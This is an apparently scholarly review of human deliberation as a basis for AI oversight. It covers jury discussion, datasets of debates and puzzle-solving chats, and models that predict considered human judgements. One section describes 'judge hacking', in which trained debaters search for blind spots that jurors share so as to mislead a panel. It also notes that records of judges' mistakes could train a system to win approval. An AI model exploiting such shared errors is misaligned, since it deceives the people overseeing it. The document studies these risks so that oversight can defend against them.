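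Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had people from a liberal and a conservative city in Colorado discuss political questions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The outcome can be better on factual matters. Carro and colleagues cite work by Joshua Becker and others in which social influence made partisan crowds more accurate and less polarised. They also cite a study in which Edoardo Baccini and colleagues found that the effect of confirmation bias on a group depends on how strong the bias is, and that small groups are more likely than large ones to reach the truth.

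### Discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested whether discussion improves people's judgements of AI debates. Their 127 participants each read a debate, gave an answer, and then joined a text chat with one to three others. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the chat after three to ten minutes. Each participant then answered again individually.

Accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it. Only 13 people ended with a different answer, six going from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66% to 71%. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would therefore accept more of them after the discussion, even though the verdicts were no more accurate.

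In another condition, 105 people each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, as nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one. This increase could easily be chance. Confidence again rose by five points.

The weighted panels' higher score, 65.3%, is weak evidence that voting beats discussion, because it counts groups while the figures for discussion count individuals, and the difference is small for samples of this size. The groups could also have combined the two methods, by talking and then voting, or by voting and then talking only where they disagreed.

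Another explanation for the lack of improvement is that everyone in a chat had read about the same dispute and done no research of their own, so they had few new facts to share. Discussion would have a better chance of helping if each rater had first spent an hour on different sources, which would also be closer to how a developer might want specialists to work.

### When the minority is right

A group can improve through discussion only if members who are right persuade members who are wrong more often than the reverse. Carro and colleagues measured this in panels of language models, so their result on minorities is not evidence about people. They told some judges to start from the true general belief about a topic and the rest to start from the false one, with one side always outnumbering the other by one judge. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels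 had judges drawn from five models and given different demographic descriptions.

The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

| Panel | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

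In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they had reported slightly higher confidence. This difference was not statistically significant. In diverse panels, incorrect minorities gave way more often than correct ones, a result that is well supported with seven judges ($p < 0.001$) but not with three ($p = 0.21$).

The evidence for conformity is much stronger. In uniform panels of three, minority judges changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority judges. When the researchers required the panel to agree, these rates were 54% and 5%, and group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Some of the fall may be because the researchers marked panels that never agreed (4%) as wrong. But most of it occurred in panels whose majority had started from the true belief, where forced agreement could reduce accuracy the most.

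Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of uniform panels of seven fell from 51% to 48%. Diversity may explain only part of this difference, because judges in the diverse panels followed the instruction to hold a false belief less faithfully, and some probably entered the discussion already knowing the right answer. The panels also differed in both models and descriptions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

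Simple votes among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 closely fit Condorcet's warning that majority voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. After the debate, panels of three were right 95% of the time when most members had the true belief and 12% of the time when most had the false one. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

Weighting votes by confidence would be risky here too. Models that started from the false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so the weighting would favour the error. People's confidence after the debate was at least some guide to their accuracy.

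### Juries that are harder to exploit

So far the debaters have not been trying to find a panel's weaknesses. Voudouris, Witte and Akata are concerned with debaters that do and, as Carro and colleagues report, propose diverse juries as a partial remedy for judge hacking. A debater can mislead a single judge with a claim which that judge gets wrong, but to mislead a jury of seven it needs a claim that at least four members get wrong in the same direction.

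Suppose each of seven judges is wrong about 1% of all possible claims. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about roughly one claim in three million. But if half of each judge's errors are ones that all the judges make, the majority will be wrong about at least one claim in 200. Voting then at best halves the error rate, and adding more judges would not reduce it further.

A trained debater will look for those shared errors. Even if the judges are independent, one claim in three million that misleads the jury may be enough for a system that can search through a very large number of claims. A jury therefore protects against judge hacking only if its members' blind spots overlap very little and a debater cannot easily find the overlaps. It also helps if each member is usually right about the kind of claim being judged, since otherwise voting makes errors more likely.

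Voudouris and colleagues leave several parts of the design open, including how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should talk, what kinds of diversity matter, and whether to combine people with AI systems. They also warn that adding jurors will not remove biases the jurors share. Variety in age, nationality or politics helps against this only as far as it leads jurors to make different mistakes. Seven people from seven countries could all be misled by the same confident legal prose, while two lawyers with similar backgrounds might disagree because one had worked for tenants and the other for landlords.

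*SLMJury* points out that choosing the panel of models with the least correlated errors requires knowing which questions each model gets wrong, which developers do not know once the models are in use. Developers can measure how much jurors' errors overlap on questions with known answers, whether the jurors are people or models. But debaters may then learn to choose other questions, on which the jurors' errors overlap more.

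## Recorded data of human deliberation

To measure how much jurors' mistakes overlap, researchers need records of what each juror thought. If a file shows only that a rater approved ChatGPT's advice about the tenant's dog, researchers can't tell whether the rater agreed from the start, changed their mind after reading the contract, or clicked at random.

A more useful record starts with the exact wording of the question and the judge's belief before hearing any argument, preferably as a probability. It then lists the arguments the judge heard, the sources they opened and the time they took. It ends with the verdict, the judge's confidence and their reasons. If the question has a correct answer, researchers also need that answer to tell whether a judge's change of mind was an improvement.

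Verdicts, scores and court rulings record what people decided, while transcripts, successive estimates and browsing histories record how they reached a decision. The first kind of data is much more common, and developers can train a model on it to predict what people decide. But it contains little about what would have changed the decision, which matters for predicting what people would conclude with more time or a better argument.

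### Puzzles with known answers

Some of the most complete records come from groups solving puzzles. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023) contains 500 group chats about the Wason card selection task, a standard puzzle in reasoning research. Participants see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and know that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could.

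The 1,579 participants each answered alone, discussed the puzzle in a text chat, usually in groups of about three, and then answered again. The share who answered correctly rose from 11% to 33%. According to the paper's abstract, 64% of groups found a better solution than their members had found individually, but the improvement was in their average score. A group can raise its average without doing better than its best member, for example when one person who is already right convinces another.

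In 43.8% of the groups where at least one person was right after the chat, nobody had been right before it. This figure is better evidence that groups discovered something new. Groups talked a member out of the correct answer in only 4% of all chats.

DeliData has no comparison group of people who reconsidered their answers without discussion, so part of the improvement may come from a second look at the cards. Karadzhov and colleagues also discarded 160 chats, about a quarter of those they collected from paid online workers, because they were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active participants. The published chats are therefore probably better than a typical conversation between such workers.

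Annotators labelled all 14,003 utterances by role, such as proposing a solution or giving a reason. They also marked "probing" utterances, which prompt others to speak or explain without adding information. Probing made up 17.3% of utterances in groups that found the answer even though no member had started with it, compared with 14.4% in groups where a member had.

The card puzzle needs only a few steps of reasoning, while the chess problems in *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) can require people to think several moves ahead. The dataset, released in June 2026, contains 321 group discussions. People chose among five possible moves alone, then chose again after a group chat. A chess program ranked the moves, so a choice could be better or worse instead of only right or wrong. One scoring rule gives 1 point for the best move, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and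 so on. By this rule, the average score rose from 0.473 before the chat to 0.552 after it. Scores improved in 157 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114.

The average can therefore improve even when more than a third of groups do worse. Zhu and colleagues also labelled whether people hedged, for instance by writing "maybe" or "I think". Groups that ended up doing better than any member's first answer tended to hedge and to keep reasoning for longer. This is only a correlation, and people may hedge more on positions where there is still something to discover.

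In both datasets, people judged puzzles, not AI outputs, and had no sources to consult, such as legal guides. Karadzhov and colleagues also tried their labelling method on 110 utterances from another study, in which groups looked for AI-generated text. That task is closer to oversight, but people can recognise that an AI wrote a paragraph without knowing whether it is true.

Simulated chats would be much cheaper to collect than human ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used DeliData to compare human groups with groups of language models, and found that the models agreed more than the people did. A developer who used simulated chats in place of human ones would probably underestimate how often a human panel stays divided.

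### Opinions before and after discussion

Deliberative polls deal with political questions that have no official answer. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes America in One Room, one of the best-known deliberative polls. In 2019, 526 registered voters took part in it. Anyone may download and reuse the data.

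*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed three online polls. Stanford University ran two of them with Meta, in 2022 and 2023, with 6,342 and 1,529 respondents. Both included control groups who answered each poll's two surveys without deliberating, and their opinions generally converged between the surveys. As with DeliData, a researcher who saw only the participants' answers might wrongly attribute such convergence to discussion.

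The third poll, Shaping Our Future, had no control group, but Goyal and colleagues could connect what 617 people said in 116 discussions with how their opinions changed. They could not connect the two clearly for the polls with Meta, because the transcripts did not match the survey questions well. So none of the three polls has both a control group and a clear link between arguments and changes of opinion.

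In Shaping Our Future, groups moved further towards a proposal when more of what their members said supported it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when they introduced new ideas. This is encouraging if the justifications were good reasons, but the justification rating depended on whether a speaker gave examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can mislead.

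Some researchers treat the opinions people reach in these polls as a standard for AI. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses four American polls to check whether language models shift users' views in the same direction as deliberation did. Researchers have used other datasets to train models or test them against people. ThinkAgain contains fast and slow judgements, DeliberationBank contains opinions and ratings of summaries, and Psych-101 contains choices from psychology experiments. A fourth, from the AI mediator Habermas Machine, includes data from a virtual citizens' assembly, which *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes as lacking the usual expert testimony.

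### Debates and their judges

Public debates provide complete arguments and a clear result. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) collects 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the winner is the side whose share of the vote grows more. In the debate on "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5, both partly from people who had been undecided.

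Totals like these don't show how many people changed their minds. A side that gains 20 points may have won over 20% of the audience and lost nobody, or won over 35% and lost 15%. Winning shows that a side persuaded more people, not that it was right. Winning teams received more laughter during the discussion, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that the votes were meaningful, but it could also mean that audiences reward entertaining speakers. According to *Winning on the Merits* (2017), the speakers and audiences are more educated than those in most public debates, so the results may not apply to other debates.

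Trained judges decide competitive debates. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) collects 32 tournament debates, with official scores for all 256 speeches and the final ranking of the four teams in each debate. These speech scores are much more informative than the results available for *Debatrix* (2024), which includes 22 championship debates but records only the winning teams. However, a score does not show what the judge liked about a speech.

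Judging a competitive debate also differs from overseeing AI. Teams in DebateBench had 15 minutes to prepare without the internet, and the rules told judges to decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would and to discount specialist ideas that a speaker did not explain. A rater assessing legal advice should instead look up anything they don't know. Tiwari and colleagues also used AI to transcribe the speeches and correct their grammar, then checked the transcripts by hand. The corrections make the text easier to read but may remove hesitations that influenced the judges.

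Other collections contain evidence but no decisions. American debaters use "cards", which are excerpts from articles with a short summary of the point each supports. They underline the parts they consider important. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) contains 187,386 cards. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) expanded this to more than 3.5 million documents, many of them near-duplicates. The cards are useful for studying selective quotation because they show what debaters chose to emphasise, but they do not record whether the evidence convinced a judge.

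### Arguments, rulings and reviews

Online discussions are far more plentiful. Karadzhov and colleagues mention a collection of 91 million Wikipedia discussions, together with the edits under discussion. Researchers can see which edit survived, but usually not whether it was correct. On the forum Change My View, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that changed their minds, so the recorded changes of mind come from people who volunteered to be persuaded.

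Court opinions contain unusually careful reasons, and Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project has made more than six million American decisions available. But a court writes its opinion to justify a result to the parties and to later courts, and the judges' private discussions normally stay confidential. A reversal by a higher court shows that other judges disagreed, which is some evidence of a mistake but does not independently establish the correct answer.

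Peer review is closer to what a rater does, because a reviewer reads a technical text and gives both a score and reasons. The PeerRead dataset (2018) contains about 10,700 reviews. Several people often review the same paper, so researchers can measure how much reviewers disagree, but they can't easily tell which reviewer was right, since a paper's later reputation depends partly on whether reviewers accepted it.

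Think-aloud studies, in which participants say whatever comes to mind while they work, record deliberation most directly. Transcribing and coding the speech by hand takes so long that most studies have been small, but software now does much of this work. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), 640 people thought aloud while trying to combine four numbers to make 24. A similar recording of a rater judging legal advice might show that they never read past the first paragraph. It would probably not show why confident prose seemed convincing, because people may not notice its influence.

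### Expert comments on flawed answers

A rater can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. They might reject the advice about the dog because of a spelling mistake, without noticing that it ignores the contract. To detect this, researchers need to know where the real flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of correct and flawed answers in which experts marked or explained the errors.

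The largest dataset has 648 programming problems, each with a program that may contain a bug. Two programmers first judged whether the program worked, then read AI-written arguments for and against it. In 323 of the 648 cases, they found problems in the argument that reached the correct conclusion. All these arguments would count as successes in a dataset that recorded only conclusions.

For another of the five datasets, specialists reviewed every sentence of 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. In 18% of the 4,843 sentences, only one reviewer saw a problem, and Recchia and colleagues labelled these sentences ambiguous. Such cases are worth keeping because a model trained to predict judgements should learn that experts sometimes disagree.

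Experts disagreed more on 319 medical questions that Recchia and colleagues had selected so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question with access to GPT-4's answer and the internet, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 questions, neither clinician gave the official answer. The clinicians or the official answers may have been wrong, or British and American medical practice may differ. The researchers kept these questions but marked them as unreliable.

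What the clinicians knew about GPT-4 may also have affected their answers. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that GPT-4 got only 20% right. One clinician, who worked on all the questions, then agreed with it 58% of the time, down from 69%. The warning had no detectable effect on the group of doctors who gave second opinions. This is weak evidence about the warning's effect, because the questions before and after it also differed. It is still a good reason to record the instructions that judges receive.

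These datasets are among the few that contain detailed human judgements of AI outputs. However, most of the texts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in three of the datasets the researchers had a model insert the errors. Mistakes by a current model trained against human judges could be much harder to find.

| Collection | Size | Belief before and after | Reasons | Correct answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
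| DeliData | 500 chats | Each person's answers | In the chat | Yes | Open |
| DeliChess | 321 discussions | Each person's answers | In the chat | Ranking by a chess program | Open |
| Intelligence Squared | 108 debates | Audience totals | No | No | Open |
| DebateBench | 32 debates | No | Scores only | No | Made from public videos |
| OpenDebateEvidence | 3.5 million documents | No | No | No | Open, with 26 columns removed |
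| PeerRead | About 10,700 reviews | No | Yes | No | Open |
| FindTheFlaws | Five sets of 95 to 648 questions | No | Comments on errors | Yes, some disputed | Open |

### Measuring the quality of deliberation

When a question has no correct answer, researchers often rate the discussion itself. The Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists introduced in 2003, covers equal participation, the level and content of justifications, respect, and willingness to look for constructive solutions. The Listening Quality Index also measures whether participants feel heard. The Deliberative Reason Index uses surveys before and after a discussion to assess the reasoning of the whole group instead of individual contributions.

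AQuA combines many such ratings into a single score for an online comment. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues describe it in *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Language-driven Deliberation Technology* (2024), which Hautli-Janisz, Lapesa and colleagues edited. Trained coders rated German comments on 20 criteria, and the researchers trained a model to predict each rating. If $s_k$ is a comment's rating from 0 to 3 on criterion $k$, its score before rescaling is

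$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k s_k.$$

The weight $w_k$ is the correlation between that criterion and ordinary readers' opinions of whether a comment was deliberative. Proposing a solution has a weight of 0.40, giving a justification 0.29 and stating a fact 0.18. A comment with the top rating for both a fact and a justification therefore gets about 1.4 points from these two criteria. A genuine question has a weight of −0.07, so asking one slightly lowers the score.

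The score thus measures how deliberative a comment looks to readers. The criterion for facts applies to any factual claim, true or false, so a well-argued falsehood about housing law would score well. The penalty for questions also seems odd given DeliData, where probing was more common in groups that worked out an answer no member had started with. Political comments and card puzzles are very different, but a developer who wants correct verdicts should be cautious about rewarding discussions for a high score.

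AI can apply such ratings cheaply. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with eight research assistants on 30 statements. The standard was the average of the other assistants' ratings. GPT-4 came closer to it than individual assistants did, but groups of three assistants did better than GPT-4 on all four criteria, which included justification and novelty. Goyal and colleagues later used a language model to code all 6,232 statements from Shaping Our Future.

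Both analyses left out statements shorter than 100 characters, partly because the speech-recognition software was less reliable on them. In DeliData, the average utterance is under nine words, so a similar rule would remove most of the chat, including short questions such as "Why 7?" that might have changed somebody's mind.

### Joining arguments, evidence and verdicts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University, who also ran the debates about detective stories, propose a database for recording debates in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*. Each record would have three linked parts. The dialogue contains every turn in order, with its speaker and stage of the debate. The evidence contains each source and excerpt, with ratings of qualities such as relevance and the author's credibility. The adjudication trace contains the judge's verdict and stated reasons. So far the database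 is only a plan and has no data.

The invented record below shows how this might work. It also includes the correct answer and the judge's probabilities, because the judge gives a decision only at the end of the proposed procedure.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the landlord's spoken promise allow the tenant to keep the dog? |
| Turn 1 | Speaker A, a solicitor: "The promise is binding." Evidence: an article by a housing charity |
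| Turn 2 | Speaker B, a volunteer adviser: "The contract requires changes to be in writing." Evidence: the clause itself |
| Judge's probability that A is right | 50% at first, 80% after turn 1, 70% after turn 2 |
| Verdict and reason | A wins: "A clearly knew the law." |
| Correct answer | B is right |

The judge moved 30 points towards A after the first turn and only 10 points back after reading a clause that contradicts the first speaker's claim. This could be anchoring on that claim, or the judge may have thought the clause was weak evidence. To find out, researchers could show many judges the same two statements, in reverse order for half of them. If 65% choose A when A speaks first and 45% when B does, the order explains the 20-point gap, apart from chance variation, because nothing else has changed.

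The judge's reason suggests another possible bias, the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to unrelated qualities. Researchers could test for it by swapping the two job titles and keeping the wording the same. Some extra trust in a solicitor is sensible, so a change in the verdict would not prove bias. A better test is to ask judges whether B quoted the clause accurately, which they can check in the contract. If they rate the same quotation as less accurate when it comes from a volunteer, the title is affecting a judgement that should depend only on the text.

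When researchers can't change the debates, they could look for the same effects across many existing records by fitting a model such as

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{1-P(A\text{ wins})} = \alpha + \beta F + \gamma T + \delta E.$$

Here $F$ is 1 if A spoke first and 0 otherwise, $T$ is 1 if A had the more impressive title and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is how much stronger A's evidence was than B's. A positive $\beta$ suggests that judges favour the first speaker, and the gap between 65% and 45% corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.8. A positive $\gamma$ suggests a halo effect, but solicitors may argue better in ways that $E$ does not measure, which would make the halo effect look larger than it is.

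The ratings of evidence are another weak point. Many of the ratings that Liu and colleagues propose, such as the strength of an argument and the credibility of its author, resemble the 25 that Roush and colleagues had a language model add to 85,600 debate cards. Roush and colleagues warn that they have not checked the model's ratings against expert ratings on a large scale. If the model also rates evidence higher because its source has a title, it will overrate the solicitor's evidence, and the equation will then attribute part of the judges' halo effect to the quality of the evidence.

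### Reasons that people construct afterwards

The judge in the invented record does not mention that A spoke first. A real judge might not either, even if the speaking order had decided the verdict. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. No shopper gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

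The reasons people give may be rationalisations, constructed to make sense of a decision that had other causes. A model trained on them could learn to write convincing explanations without learning what determines people's judgements. Court opinions and peer reviews are especially prone to this problem because their writers know that others will scrutinise their reasons. Reasons are still useful when researchers can compare them with behaviour. For example, if a rater claims to have relied on a contract, researchers can check the record to see whether the rater opened it.

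Asking judges for a probability after each turn provides another check, but it may change how they think. A judge who has just entered 80% may be reluctant to enter 30% a minute later. Researchers could measure this effect by asking only some judges for intermediate estimates and comparing their final verdicts with those of the other judges.

It is also unclear whom the existing records represent. Deliberative polls try to recruit representative samples, but most other collections record people who chose to take part, such as paid online workers, debate audiences or forum users. DeliChess participants also had to pass a test of basic chess skills. These groups may be more willing than others to change their minds, or more used to arguing. A developer whose raters are housing lawyers would have to check whether they show the same patterns.

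### Consent and privacy

The details that make a record informative can also identify people. In late May 2026, the website Hugging Face removed OpenDebateEvidence because it contained personal information about debaters, many of them high school students. Roush and colleagues had shortened the debaters' names to two letters, but another column contained the original file names, which included full surnames and schools. This information was already public but spread across two systems, and the dataset made it easy to connect a student with a school, an opponent, a judge and every argument they had used.

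The dataset returned at the end of July without 26 of its 45 columns, including those for the judge, tournament and round. Roush and colleagues, who left the text of the evidence unchanged, consider this a small loss for studying arguments, but it is a much greater loss for studying judges. They suggest comparing the language model's ratings of evidence with debate results, which a researcher could now find only by matching the text against public websites, undoing the anonymisation.

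*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments on persuasive AI in which researchers recorded each conversation and measured people's attitudes before and after it. In September 2026, the researchers also invited participants to a follow-up survey, a median of four and a half to ten months after their conversations, depending on the experiment. This record is unusually rich, but only 24 example transcripts are public. UK AISI does not allow researchers to share the rest with outsiders, because they often contain personal details and because somebody could use them to train more persuasive models. Anyone can download the other data needed to reproduce the results.

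Records of judges' mistakes could be misused in the same way, since a list of the arguments that misled people could be used to train a system to win approval. Removing the judges' personal details would not reduce this risk. Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by collecting no personal information and asking participants not to reveal any in the chat, as Karadzhov and colleagues did. But then nobody can use the data to find out whether, for example, landlords and tenants make different mistakes about the same advice. A developer would need to know this to choose a jury whose errors cancel out.

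## Training models to predict considered judgements

Developers can also train models on records of deliberation. If a lawyer needs an hour to judge one answer properly, no developer can afford a million such judgements, but a model that had learned to predict the lawyer's conclusions could predict each one in seconds. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to train such models on a mixture of fast and slow judgements.

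### Many fast judgements and a few slow ones

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pieces of legal advice in 45 seconds each and approve 700. They then judge 50 of the 1,000 again, spending ten minutes on each with the government's guide open. They still approve 21 of the 35 they had approved, and they now approve three of the 15 they had rejected. A very simple model could use these figures to give every piece approved in the first round a 60% chance of being approved after ten minutes' research, and every rejected piece a 20% chance. It would predict about 480 approvals if the raters researched all 1,000. The two rounds take the raters about 21 hours, whereas spending ten minutes on all 1,000 would take about 167 hours.

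This model treats all approved answers alike. A better one would learn which approvals are likely to be reversed, such as approvals of advice that relies on a landlord's spoken promise. Evans and colleagues wanted models to recognise when fast judgements are a good substitute for slow ones, as they are when a question is very easy, or so hard that more thought makes no difference.

They write $h(q,u,t)$ for the probability that person $u$ gives to statement $q$ being true, where $t$ is 0, 1 or 2 for a fast, medium or slow judgement. The model's prediction is $\hat h$. Its training data contains judgements of all three kinds, but its score depends only on slow judgements that it has not seen:

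$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\big[h(q,u,2)-\hat h(q,u,2)\big]^2,$$

where $T$ is the set of question-and-person pairs in the test. The target is the person's answer and not the truth. If a housing adviser would still be wrong after an hour's research, the model scores best by predicting the wrong answer.

One proposal for keeping AI systems aligned is to have them decide as a person would at every step. Evans and colleagues, whose motivation was AI safety, argue that this is promising only if the systems imitate people's deliberate judgements. A system that made thousands of such judgements a second might achieve more than any person while remaining understandable. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford University, adds in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that the models should be well calibrated, even in unfamiliar situations, so that they can hand questions to a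 person when their confidence is low.

### The 2018 experiment

Participants used a website called ThinkAgain. In one task they answered estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, then 60 seconds to revise it and another 180 seconds to revise it again. In the other task they judged statements by American politicians and journalists, such as a claim about how many jobs Ohio had lost since a stimulus package. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The verdicts of professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact served as the ground truth.

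The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. The researchers had used paid workers in a pilot, but struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without also rewarding people for looking up the answers.

Every participant who gave a fast judgement also gave a slow one, so the researchers imitated a dataset that would be cheaper to collect by hiding most of the slow judgements from the models. They ran each model with 100%, 10% and 3% of the slow judgements in the training data. The table shows the mean squared error on the test set.

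| Prediction method | Politics: 100% | 10% | 3% | Estimation: 100% | 10% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical linear regression | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
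| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| People's average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The best model on the estimation task had a squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. Taking square roots gives a typical miss of about 31 percentage points for the model and 37 for the constant guess. The improvement was much smaller on politics.

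Hiding slow judgements from the models hurt their predictions surprisingly little. On both tasks, the best models kept about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing 50% when they had only 3% of the slow judgements. But the slow judgements didn't differ much from the fast ones, so this result is not strong evidence for the approach as a whole.

The last two rows show imaginary models that are given the correct answers. Predicting the truth with full confidence did badly because people are seldom fully confident. If someone gives a true statement a 70% chance, predicting 100% produces a squared error of 0.09, while predicting 50% produces only 0.04. On politics, a model would have beaten every real model by predicting people's average answer to true statements when the statement was true and their average answer to false statements when it was false, without any information about the person.

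### Why the data fell short

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea, and much of their report explains what went wrong.

Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People could stop early, so a "slow" judgement might have taken under 30 seconds. A new dataset would need questions on which research often changes the answer and a little more work usually improves it slightly, because otherwise people will not bother to continue. The question about the tenant's dog is a reasonable candidate, because a rater can read the contract, then the guide, then the rules on spoken agreements, and might change their mind at each stage. Researchers should also record how long each person actually worked.

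The models could not learn much about individuals either, because the median participant answered only five questions in each task. If someone is right 70% of the time, their score on five questions will typically be off by about 20 percentage points through luck, compared with about 5 points on 100 questions. Evans and colleagues could not rule out that the best two-thirds of their participants were equally skilled. The regression model, which ignored who was answering, did about as well as any other model. The researchers recommend many more answers per person, practice questions and less ambiguous wording.

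A single probability also contains little information about how someone thinks. Most slow judgements of true statements fell between 60% and 100%, so there was little variation to predict. Ratings on several scales or written reviews would contain more information, though they are harder to model. The researchers had planned a task of this kind, in which scientists would judge how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research, but too few volunteers took part.

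Finally, the models could not use the questions' wording. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models of the time that the researchers tried overfitted, meaning that they learned peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over. The models that worked relied on other people's answers to the same question, so they could not usefully predict answers to a question nobody had answered yet. A developer supervising a model's new outputs constantly faces such questions.

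Ought has discontinued ThinkAgain, but the questions and answers remain public in a repository also called *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

### What language models changed

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to predict how people choose between gambles using less human data. For example, a person might be asked whether to take an even chance of winning or losing $100. The standard datasets covered only 90 and 210 choice problems, and ordinary machine learning did badly on them. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 more problems for one dataset and 85,000 for the other, and used an existing psychological theory to predict people's choices. They trained a neural network on these predictions, then adjusted it using the small amount of real data. Because the network already approximated people's choices, the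 real data was needed only to correct it. The network beat the previous best results on both datasets.

Large language models start with much broader knowledge of this kind, because their training text contains so many examples of people arguing, explaining and changing their minds. They can process a question nobody has answered before and can often answer it correctly, which the 2018 results suggest is useful for predicting people. This solves much of the problem with wording. However, a repeat of the 2018 experiment on the original political statements would be hard to interpret, because a current model may have seen PolitiFact's verdicts during training.

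Predicting considered judgements with a language model still requires slow judgements that differ from fast ones. A model that predicts people's judgements by predicting the truth will do well where careful people reach the right answer. It will do badly in the cases where they stay wrong, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

### Ten million choices

Centaur is the largest attempt to train a language model on human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. It records each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. During training, the model received all of this text, but its score depended only on how well it predicted the person's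 choices, so it wasn't trained to reproduce the instructions.

Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing. They measured the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (56%), and specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur also did better than the alternatives when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a task with two.

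The test most relevant to deliberation used logic questions based on a law school admission test. Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur again did better than Llama, scoring 1.65 compared with 1.92 (lower is better), but a score of 1.65 means that it typically gave people's answers a probability of only about 19%. Most of Psych-101 concerns learning and simple decisions, so it has limited relevance to how people evaluate a page of legal advice.

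Critics question what Centaur learned. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with one to always choose the option labelled J. A model that followed this instruction would have stopped predicting people's choices, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the list of past choices.

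Past choices help predict later ones, since people tend to repeat themselves or alternate, and Centaur was most accurate with the full text. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof without refuting the broader programme. Predicting from past choices alone could also mislead a developer. If a rater has approved nine answers in a row, a model can predict a tenth approval without reading the answer, and it will usually be right unless the answer is bad.

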